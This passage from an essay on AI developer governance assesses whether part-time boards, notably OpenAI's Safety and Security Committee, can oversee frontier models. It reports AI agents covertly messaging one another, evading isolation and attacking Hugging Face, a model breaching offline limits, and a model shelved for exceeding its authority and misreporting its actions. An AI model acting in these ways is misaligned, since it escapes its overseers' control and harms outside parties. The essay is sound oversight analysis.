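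Gilson and Gordon took the idea from private equity, where boards rarely have more than six members and sometimes meet weekly. The private equity firm's senior staff and analysts spend thousands of hours a year on each company. This approach has a long record, and they argue that it helps explain private equity's financial success, though borrowing and tax advantages also contributed, especially in the early years. No public company is well known for having adopted their full plan. Under that plan, the part-time directors would keep responsibility for compliance while the empowered directors dealt with strategy. An AI developer that wanted better safety oversight would have to give the analysts and the extra time to the safety committee instead.

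### Full-time public officials

Some public bodies have full-time members who oversee dangerous or complicated institutions. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, has five Bank officials and four part-time outsiders.

| Body | Members | Term | Time | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve Board | 7 governors | 14 years | Full-time | President, with the Senate's consent |
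| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 commissioners | 5 years | Full-time | President, with the Senate's consent |
| Bank of England Monetary Policy Committee | 4 external members out of 9 | 3 years, renewable once | About 3 days a week | Chancellor of the Exchequer |

By law, Fed governors must give all their working time to the job, and NRC commissioners may have no other employment. Congress evidently thought that overseeing banks and nuclear reactors was too much to combine with another career. Like Walker's view of bank directors, this is a judgement, and it doesn't show that full-time members prevent accidents. The Fed had full-time governors when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, and its review found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they did find.

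The Bank of England's experience suggests that part-time outsiders can be useful if they have enough time and support. An external member of its Monetary Policy Committee works three days a week, or about 1,080 hours a year, four times what OpenAI reported for its directors. Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in *Insiders and Outsiders at the Bank of England* (2003) that external members dissented more often than the Bank's officials. This shows that they were not simply following the staff, though it doesn't prove that their dissent led to better decisions. In 1999 the external members complained that they had too little research help, and the Bank then gave them economists of their own.

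Interest rates are easier to oversee part-time than AI models are. The committee makes eight scheduled decisions a year about one main number, largely from published statistics. Decisions to release a model are somewhat similar, but a model could escape from its test environment on any day, and an external member who works from Monday to Wednesday may not be working when it happens.

The comparison with public bodies fails mainly because directors have less power. A nuclear plant's owner cannot dismiss an NRC commissioner for ordering a shutdown, but a company's shareholders can usually replace its directors. The NRC also earns no profit from a plant that stays open. Its commissioners have a large professional staff and can compare dozens of reactors, while a director sees one company from inside. The Bank of England publishes how each committee member voted, so members have to defend their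 choices in public, whereas boards keep their votes private.

Legal protection for public officials has limits as well. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without giving a reason, although the statute allowed removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. In August he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations about her mortgages that she denied. A safety director's contract would offer less protection than a federal statute if the person with a majority of the votes wanted to remove the director. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) applies lessons from such agencies to developers' safety teams rather than to their directors.

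### Arrangements in between

A developer could increase the time its board spends on safety without asking every director to work full-time. The table compares several arrangements for a board with eight outside directors, the number OpenAI listed for 2024. It assumes 260 hours a year for a part-time director and 1,800 for anyone full-time.

| Arrangement | Directors' hours a year | Staff hours a year |
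|---|---|---|
| Eight part-time directors | 2,080 | 0 |
| A full-time chair and seven part-time directors | 3,620 | 0 |
| Three full-time and five part-time directors | 6,700 | 0 |
| Eight part-time directors with five full-time staff | 2,080 | 9,000 |
| Eight full-time directors | 14,400 | 0 |

A full-time chair is the smallest change, and close to what Walker recommended for major British banks. The chair could follow incidents as they develop and decide when to call the other directors together. But the other seven directors would then depend on the chair's account of the company much as they now depend on the chief executive's. If the chair became too friendly with management, the whole board would lose its independent source of information, and might not notice for years.

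With two or three full-time members, each can check the others' impressions, and the part-time members can keep enough distance to notice if their full-time colleagues have started to sound like executives. This arrangement fits the case for full-time work fairly well, because only some directors need to follow daily decisions, and the board can handle pay or strategy without working full-time. Gilson and Gordon warn that committees can create silos within a board. The part-time directors might come to treat safety as someone else's job, then vote against the full-time members when a delay looked expensive. Giving the safety committee its own power to halt a model, as OpenAI has done with its Safety and Security Committee, avoids that vote.

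Staff who answer to the directors would add the most hours for the money. The idea dates back to at least 1972, when Arthur Goldberg, a former US Supreme Court justice, resigned from the board of the airline TWA after the other directors refused his proposal to give outside directors a committee with its own expert staff. An AI developer's safety committee could hire five analysts to read test results and incident logs and prepare questions. The committee would need to control the analysts' hiring, pay and dismissal, or the analysts would be in much the same position as Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The SSC has no publicly known staff of this kind.

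Analysts who work for a part-time board can't do everything a full-time director could. They have no vote, and a director who doesn't understand their report may prefer the chief executive's simpler one. They might also hope to work for the developer later. Still, good staff would make part-time directors less dependent on executives' summaries, and the directors could keep the outside careers that make it easier for them to resign.

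Independent assessors can do some of the same work. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its safety work from inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If all six work full-time, they will spend about 3,600 hours, which would take one OpenAI director almost 14 years at the reported rate.

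The assessors' access has limits that a director might not accept. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantial conversation with others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

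OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. It makes some sense to restrict what outsiders publish, since a developer has secrets to protect, but there is less reason to keep the same information from the board. Under Delaware law, a director can inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, so analysts working for the directors could ask for documents that an assessor's contract leaves out.

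## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as a test of part-time oversight

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has strong formal powers over AI models, and all of its members serve part-time. Its record is the closest thing to a direct test of part-time safety oversight at a frontier AI developer. The test is incomplete because the SSC keeps its proceedings confidential. Most of what the public knows about the committee comes from two agreements with state officials, two pages of court testimony and OpenAI's reports on its own accidents.

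### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, within weeks of the departure of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led its research on controlling very capable future models. The committee consisted of four directors (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman) and five senior employees. It could only make recommendations to the full board. It began with a 90-day review of the company's safety and security processes, so Altman was helping to judge processes that he was responsible for as chief executive.

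In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter took over as chair, and Altman left the committee. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined them.

The company's leaders would brief the new SSC on the safety tests for each major release. Together with the full board, the SSC could delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. The SSC would also receive regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release, and talk regularly to safety and security staff. It had already reviewed the safety evidence for o1, which OpenAI released in preview that month.

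OpenAI also promised a single framework with clear criteria for launching models, which the SSC would approve. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave executives the final decision on changes to its own rules and let the SSC review them. If this was the framework OpenAI promised in 2024, the SSC got a weaker role than the company had announced.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

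In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets, could have objected. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The final plan kept the nonprofit in control and left the Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the nonprofit's board.

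The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the SSC's position in most detail. In the table, "the company" is the PBC.

| Subject | Terms of the agreement | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The SSC gets "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice | The contract that defines this right |
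| Halting releases | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a model, even if the company's risk thresholds would permit its release | Which models the SSC has delayed |
| Grounds for decisions | On safety and security, SSC members and the company's directors may consider only the mission | How OpenAI decides what counts as a safety or security issue |
| The chair | The chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and see what its directors regularly receive | Whether those papers include incident reports |
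| Resources | The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | What the SSC has asked for or received |

The SSC's power to halt the release of a model that is within the thresholds is valuable because executives decide whether a model is within them. Without that power, the executives' decision could settle the question of release before the SSC took part.

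It is less clear what happens if the SSC does nothing. With a true approval right, the company must wait for the committee's approval, while with only a power to halt, the company can proceed unless the committee stops it. The agreement includes both, but the word "effective" could allow an arrangement in which silence counts as consent, as it does under the published Preparedness Framework.

Kolter said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the agreements largely confirmed authorities the SSC already had. But they also made those authorities harder to remove. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to them, and it cannot end the California agreement without his consent. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

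Kolter, the SSC's chair, receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive, but this won't help him learn of an incident if executives don't tell the directors about it. The agreement also requires members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet with California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the company quarterly, but it has no such requirement for the SSC.

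In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, though much better than the original plan. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, also one of the coalition's authors, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the SSC could hire staff, but that the commitments might not be carried out.

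### What Kolter told the court

When O'Brien asked whether the SSC had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript for 12 May 2026, in which he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the SSC had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback when it used its authority.

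This is the best available evidence that a part-time committee can affect what a frontier developer does. Kolter had chaired the SSC for about 20 months by then. If OpenAI made six major releases a year, the SSC would have reviewed ten models and formally delayed 20% of them. In the study of board minutes from eleven Israeli companies, directors disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, and six releases a year is a guess, but a committee that delays models this often probably doesn't just approve whatever it receives.

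Asking questions also seems a good use of limited time, because a director can ask for a missing test result in a few minutes and the company then has to find the answer before launching. The mention of a "final review" suggests that major models reach the SSC before release, which eases the worry that the committee's silence could count as consent.

In his testimony, though, Kolter didn't name the models in the quoted passage or explain what worried the SSC, so a delay could have been a two-day wait for a late document or a two-month wait for a new safeguard. He was also describing his own committee, in a case where it helped OpenAI to show that the nonprofit had real control. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the SSC, or that the SSC has only asked for things they didn't mind giving.

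OpenAI has apparently never stated how often the SSC meets. If it reviews every major release, its members must confer at least several times a year, but they could do that by phone or in writing. All of Kolter's examples concern releases, but the Hugging Face incident two months later developed during testing.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The dates come mostly from OpenAI's later disclosures, many of them collected by Not For Private Gain.

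| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents have begun exchanging messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems |
| By the end of May | A team has noticed messages between agents that should be isolated, but does not understand their significance |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a test of hacking skills, and advise that they need not stop it |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI's repair also wipes the message board |
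| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and at about this time the agents find another way to communicate |
| 11–13 July | Around 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances before the attack to see that something was wrong. Nobody outside the company knows whether any of these warnings reached the SSC. The committee's known role began after the attack, when OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee the investigation.

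If nobody told the SSC about the danger, its powers were useless because the reporting failed. If somebody did, its members either misjudged the danger or failed to act on it. In that case the SSC is overseeing an investigation that ought to examine its own conduct, and an outsider would be a better choice to oversee that part.

Lack of expertise is a less convincing explanation. The SSC included a professor of machine learning and the former head of US Cyber Command. Between them, they would probably have understood a report that isolated agents were sending each other messages during a hacking test, but they would still have needed someone to pick that report out of everything else happening at the company.

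It is also unclear whether a different committee would have prevented the attack. Models from Anthropic and Meta, which have different boards, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left them in environments without proper isolation. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious and argues it was foreseeable, but the wider pattern suggests the whole industry was careless about containing models during tests.

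### Whether more meetings would have helped

When meetings are evenly spaced, the chance that one falls within a given period is the period's length divided by the interval between meetings, up to 100%. The next table applies this to the three warnings. For the messages, the period starts on 31 May because the exact day the team noticed them is not public.

| Schedule | Between 31 May and the attack (41 days) | Between 27 June and the attack (14 days) | Between 4 July and the restart (3 days) |
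|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 45% | 15% | 3% |
| Every two months | 67% | 23% | 5% |
| Eight times a year | 90% | 31% | 7% |
| Monthly | 100% | 46% | 10% |
| Weekly | 100% | 100% | 43% |

Even a committee that met eight times a year would probably have met between the first warning and the attack. After 27 June, only a weekly schedule would have guaranteed a meeting in time. A weekly committee would still, more likely than not, not have met between the server crash and the restart, especially as 4 July was a Saturday and a public holiday.

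A meeting alone would not have stopped the test, so the full calculation has three parts:

chance of stopping the test = chance of a meeting × chance that staff raise the problem × chance that the directors stop the test

On 27 June the staff who looked into the activity thought the test could continue, so they had little reason to report it to the SSC. Suppose there was a 20% chance that they would have reported it anyway, and a 50% chance that the directors would then have stopped the test. A committee that met weekly would have had a 10% chance of preventing the attack, and one that met quarterly would have had a 1.5% chance. If a rule had made staff report such events 90% of the time and call a special meeting within two days, the chance would have been 45%, however often the committee normally met. These probabilities are invented, but the reporting rule would have to be very unreliable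 for weekly meetings to work as well.

The rule would also have needed a trigger that didn't require staff to judge how serious an event was. A duty to report any communication between agents that should be isolated would have applied in May, even though the team that noticed the messages didn't understand them.

OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, and in October it described testing the new system on recorded activity from the attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood, so the system might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

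Thirty hours gives a security team ample time to act, but a committee that meets weekly has only an 18% chance of meeting in that time, and one that meets monthly has about a 4% chance. A full-time director might be on the phone within an hour, but it would be safer to let the engineers on duty stop the test without asking anyone. The SSC could do more by setting limits beforehand. It might have taken an hour to approve a ban on unmonitored hacking tests, and that ban would have covered the July tests.

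A later incident shows how much depends on staff. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet despite restrictions meant to keep it offline. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The training run ended about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Staff may reasonably have spent some of that time working out what had happened, but the SSC could ask whether they should stop first and investigate afterwards.

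### Part-time members without known staff

Not For Private Gain criticizes the SSC partly because its members work part-time, but the coalition seems at least as worried about their lack of staff support. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit has anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations. In September, the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

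OpenAI says the SSC draws on the company's own safety and security teams, which have far more people than the nonprofit could hire. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor replied that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer accurately describes where the researchers work, but Not For Private Gain objects that it leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company.

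The SSC has to get its evidence from safety teams that answer to the executives whose decisions it reviews. Those executives can also reorganise the teams, which can affect the flow of information. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

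Under the agreement with California, if the nonprofit and the company can't agree on what staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore insist on five analysts for the SSC over the company's objections. If the SSC has no staff, that is at least partly because the board hasn't insisted, although most of its members are also directors of the company that would pay.

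Delaware's attorney general, by contrast, hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the restructuring when she reviewed it. California's attorney general can also hire experts to examine certain major transactions at OpenAI's expense. The SSC might have similar help that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, or it may rely entirely on what Kolter and his colleagues can read in their spare time.

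### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, but Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards. The Foundation's version is more likely to be right, since the Foundation appoints the directors of both boards.

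Christiano's exact position matters because OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides the SSC's chair would sit only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that grades the company on its commitments, acknowledges that Christiano met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline. It adds that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards, and suggests that OpenAI chose the timing for publicity. The California agreement calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean someone already on the nonprofit's board in 2025. Delaware's version calls only for two nonprofit-only directors, which OpenAI now has.

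Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. New directors are rarely this blunt about their company's main product. Someone who believes those figures has good reason to give the SSC more than the 5 hours a week that OpenAI reported for its directors in 2024.

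Other AI safety researchers disagreed online about the appointment. One former OpenAI employee argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, himself included, to behave with less integrity, and expected Christiano to stop speaking frankly about AI companies. Others thought it sensible to have both people seeking influence inside powerful institutions and critics outside them. Another commenter welcomed the SSC's power to delay releases, but said that most of the danger comes from training and internal use.

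Some people also asked whether Christiano was free to criticise OpenAI. He confirmed that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage it, and that he had not discussed this publicly before. He said he owned no OpenAI shares, which makes him more financially independent than some of his colleagues. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that D'Angelo has a personal stake in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract.

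With Christiano, the SSC has two members who can judge a technical safety argument for themselves, and each can check the other's reasoning. He and Kolter are also the only directors who don't owe separate duties to the company. But the appointment doesn't solve the staffing problem.

### The autumn of 2026

OpenAI promised California that it would report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around late October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had delayed models, how it learned of incidents and what staff it had. OpenAI could answer two of those questions in a paragraph each, without revealing anything about how its models work.

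In October the SSC received the letter from three dismissed safety employees. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to ensure that its models' behaviour could still be monitored, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The company announced its first four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It isn't known whether the SSC acted on the letter. A board committee that wanted engineers to speak freely would have good reason to look into the dismissals itself, even if it then concluded that the company had acted properly.

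OpenAI has also been slow to revise its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking abilities. The existing framework had left the safeguards for such models to a future update, due before any model reached that level. No finished revision appears to be public.

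The SSC could have refused to let OpenAI release Astra until the new rules were ready. A delay just to finish a document might have achieved little, since OpenAI did add safeguards, including tighter network access and more monitoring. But safeguards that a company designs for one model, under pressure to release it, are easier to weaken than rules it wrote in advance. The old framework also predates the restructuring, so it doesn't mention the SSC's power to halt a model. An employee who consulted it during a dispute could easily underestimate what the SSC can do.

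After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, then resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the pause as having "a real competitive cost". Even a part-time committee could have reserved the decision to restart for itself, but OpenAI has not made clear whether the SSC ordered the pause, approved the restart or was only told about them.

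The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authority and in telling users accurately what it had done. Her explanation, as Mint reported it, didn't mention the SSC. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* cited the pause and the shelved model, and described the SSC as overseeing risk decisions in general.

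Executives may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra purely on their own judgement. They may also have expected the SSC to reject it, in which case the committee's veto worked without being used. Outsiders can't tell from the public record which explanation is right. A model that executives wanted to release and the SSC held back would be a better test of the committee's power. Kolter's two formal requests may have been such cases, but OpenAI has not identified the models or explained what changed before their release.

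## Other designs proposed for safety oversight

OpenAI's SSC has strong legal powers, but its members are part-time and it has no publicly known staff. Most other proposals also keep directors part-time, but give some of the oversight to another body, such as a panel of outside experts, a team of auditors or a trust that chooses the directors. A few of these bodies could take over some of the directors' work, but the rest mainly produce information that someone on the board has to read.

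### What developers had put in writing

The December 2025 study of twelve developers' safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues shows how much of this existed in writing before the incidents of 2026. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% for not mentioning a practice, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for a partial account, 50% for moderate, 75% for substantial, 90% for excellent and 100% for exemplary. Words like "may" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher gave the initial governance scores, and two others reviewed them.

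One criterion was whether a board committee oversees risk. The study found board-level oversight at three of the twelve developers, but only two of them, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver, had such a committee. Each scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved the safety policy and received reports on models but had no risk committee. The other nine developers scored 10% or below.

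The scores rate developers' written frameworks and don't measure whether developers follow them. For example, xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. OpenAI's 90% may be a fair score for what its framework says about the SSC, but it doesn't show that the committee hears about problems in time.

Such scores also go out of date. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. Alphabet's board set up a risk committee in October 2025, while Google DeepMind's framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The study was written by staff at SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The study discloses this and gives the reasoning behind every score so that readers can check it.

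### Ethics boards

An ethics board is a group that a company sets up, separately from its board of directors, to promote ethical conduct. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe the choices an AI company would face in creating one to reduce serious risks. The ethics board could advise the directors, review model releases, help assess risks, check the company's risk management, interpret its principles or hear from whistleblowers. Somebody at the company should already be doing most of this work, so they present an ethics board as an extra layer of defence. They also warn that staff who expect the ethics board to catch mistakes may assess risks less carefully.

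An internal ethics board consists of employees. They can easily find out what is going on in the company, but senior management can disband the board, and its members may suffer for giving unwelcome advice. An external board is a separate organisation whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding. The company could still ignore a decision and accept liability for breach of contract, which might cost less than giving up a profitable release unless the penalty is very large.

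Schuett and colleagues consider three levels of commitment: full-time, 15 to 20 hours a week, and an hour or two a week. Full-time members could study difficult cases properly and would get to know the company, but they would be expensive and hard to find. None of the external ethics boards that existed in 2023 seemed to require full-time work. The 5 hours a week that OpenAI reported for its directors in 2024 is closer to the lightest option than to the middle one. Schuett and colleagues doubt that a part-time ethics board could properly review a company's entire risk management system, because the work takes so long.

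They recommend that the company should not be able to remove members for their decisions. Removal should need a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. They also point out that an ethics board will be useless in an emergency if it can meet only when the company asks.

Part-time ethics boards at technology companies have a discouraging record. In 2019 Google announced an AI council of eight people who would meet four times a year, then shut it down a week later after protests about some of the members. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had an eleven-member ethics board that held two official meetings a year. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned. Axon paused the project amid the public criticism, so the members had some influence, but once they had resigned they could no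 longer put pressure on the company from the board.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could make binding decisions. It can overrule Meta on whether a post stays on Facebook or Instagram, but it has no say in whether Meta releases an AI model. Its members work part-time with the support of permanent staff, so it is still useful evidence about part-time boards.

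Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, and the trust funds a company that contracts with the Oversight Board's members. In 2023 there were 22 members, who reportedly earned six-figure sums and served three-year terms, renewable twice. The annual budget was $20 million, or about $900,000 per member, so much of it could go to staff and other costs. Meta paid several years in advance, which made it harder to pressure the members by threatening their funding.

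The Oversight Board's staff let its part-time members handle an enormous caseload. Users submitted well over a million appeals in 2022, and the Board published about a dozen full decisions. Staff sort through the appeals, a committee of members chooses the cases that raise important questions, and the members study those few in depth. A safety committee could treat incident logs the same way, with analysts reading everything and directors examining perhaps ten cases a year. However, the Board can take around three months over an ordinary case, which is too long to respond to a test that lets a model attack outside systems.

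Good staff have not fully solved the Oversight Board's difficulty in getting information from Facebook. When the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven of them. Later that year, after a whistleblower revealed details of a programme that gave prominent users special treatment, the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully open about it.

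Meta doesn't have to follow the Oversight Board's advice on general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the Oversight Board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily. An AI ethics board with the same powers could block one model but couldn't stop the company from loosening its safety framework.

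### Internal auditors

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the directors, usually through the audit committee, and not just to the executives whose work they examine. Jonas Schuett argued in a separate paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, that AI developers should use internal auditors for safety. He describes an arrangement common in banking, in which the teams that build and test products manage the risks, specialist risk staff advise and challenge those teams, and auditors check both groups.

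Schuett and colleagues say that internal audit can be the independent ally part-time directors need inside the company. Auditors work full-time and can usually see almost any record. They can't normally stop a release or a test, but they can inform directors who have that power. The audit committee should approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of audit to keep the auditors independent.

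At OpenAI, an auditor who compared the monitoring rules with the logs might have found that some hacking tests were running without monitoring. But auditors usually follow a yearly plan, and if the plan had scheduled the testing team for October, the audit would have come after the attack in July.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that executives can win the auditors over, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can spot bad practices. The last problem is probably the worst at an AI developer. Most auditors can check whether staff filled in a form, but far fewer can judge whether a monitoring system would catch a model trying to deceive it, and developers pay people with that skill very well to do other work.

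Few developers had promised anything like this by 2025. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest score for internal audit, 50%, because it said its framework was subject to independent internal audit. It was unclear whether the auditors would assess the risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure. OpenAI and Meta scored zero. They may well have internal auditors for their accounts, since large companies usually do, but their frameworks gave those auditors no role in AI safety.

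### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect directors would grow in steps from one seat out of five to a majority. The trust has used this power, for example to appoint Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

Caputo notes that the trustees have no financial stake in the company. In early 2026 they included three people with demanding full-time jobs elsewhere: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under the 2023 plan, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so the membership can change quickly.

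Part-time service is less of a drawback for trustees than for directors, because trustees choose directors only occasionally and rarely have to do so within days. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for the trust's role in its 2025 safety policy. This was the only high score for an oversight body outside the board of directors, and ten of the twelve developers scored zero.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot itself halt a model. If the trustees thought a release was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the model might be released before they could do so. They could, however, influence how much time directors give to the role by appointing people who agree in advance to work, say, two days a week or full-time. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced any such condition.

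Shareholders may be the main threat to the trust. In 2023 Anthropic said that a sufficiently large supermajority of them could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Such a majority might be hard to assemble, but the company's stock-market listing will bring in investors who did not choose the arrangement and may come to dislike it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom Caputo quotes, doubted that structures like this could restrain the profit motive. The trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's management on a major decision, so nobody knows how it would fare in such a dispute.

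### Protecting the safety teams

Caputo pointed out that, as of October 2024, OpenAI's board was supposed to check the chief executive but relied on information from people he had chosen. The company's Preparedness Team and Safety Advisory Group were responsible for telling the board about dangerous models. The company's leadership, which Caputo took to mean the chief executive, appointed the advisory group's members and chair, and only had to consult the board. If the Preparedness Team found a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

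The group's membership also rotated every year, which left little time to build up experience. OpenAI's framework did not protect either body from dismissal. The study of twelve frameworks found a related weakness in the 2025 version, scoring the Safety Advisory Group 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% for its ability to challenge management, partly because OpenAI's leaders could make decisions without it.

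Caputo would model safety teams on independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would have to confirm appointments to the teams, and the company could not dismiss team members at will. A separate fund, independent of the company's growth, would pay for their work. The teams would report directly to the board. Their members would remain full-time employees who see test results as they come in, and the company's leadership and board would still decide whether to stop a model.

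He admits that this would cause friction and use resources, and notes that American courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies. In 2020, for example, the Supreme Court struck down job protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That ruling concerned the president's constitutional powers, so it doesn't prevent a private company from protecting its own staff. But a company that adopts such protection voluntarily can usually drop it.

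Job protection would also need to cover whole teams. A company that can't dismiss safety researchers may still be able to close their team, move them to product work or cut off their access to models. Caputo reported that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and that the company had largely dismantled their teams.

No frontier developer appears to have adopted Caputo's model by December 2026. If OpenAI had applied it to all safety staff, the directors could have examined the reasons for dismissing Korbak, Wang and Balesni beforehand. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly served the same purpose by allowing anonymous reporting, promising to protect staff from retaliation, and letting them take complaints about the executive in charge of the policy to the directors. These rules protect people who report a breach, but not necessarily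 an analyst who annoys executives by concluding that a model is dangerous.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI progress. The first step in his plan was to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

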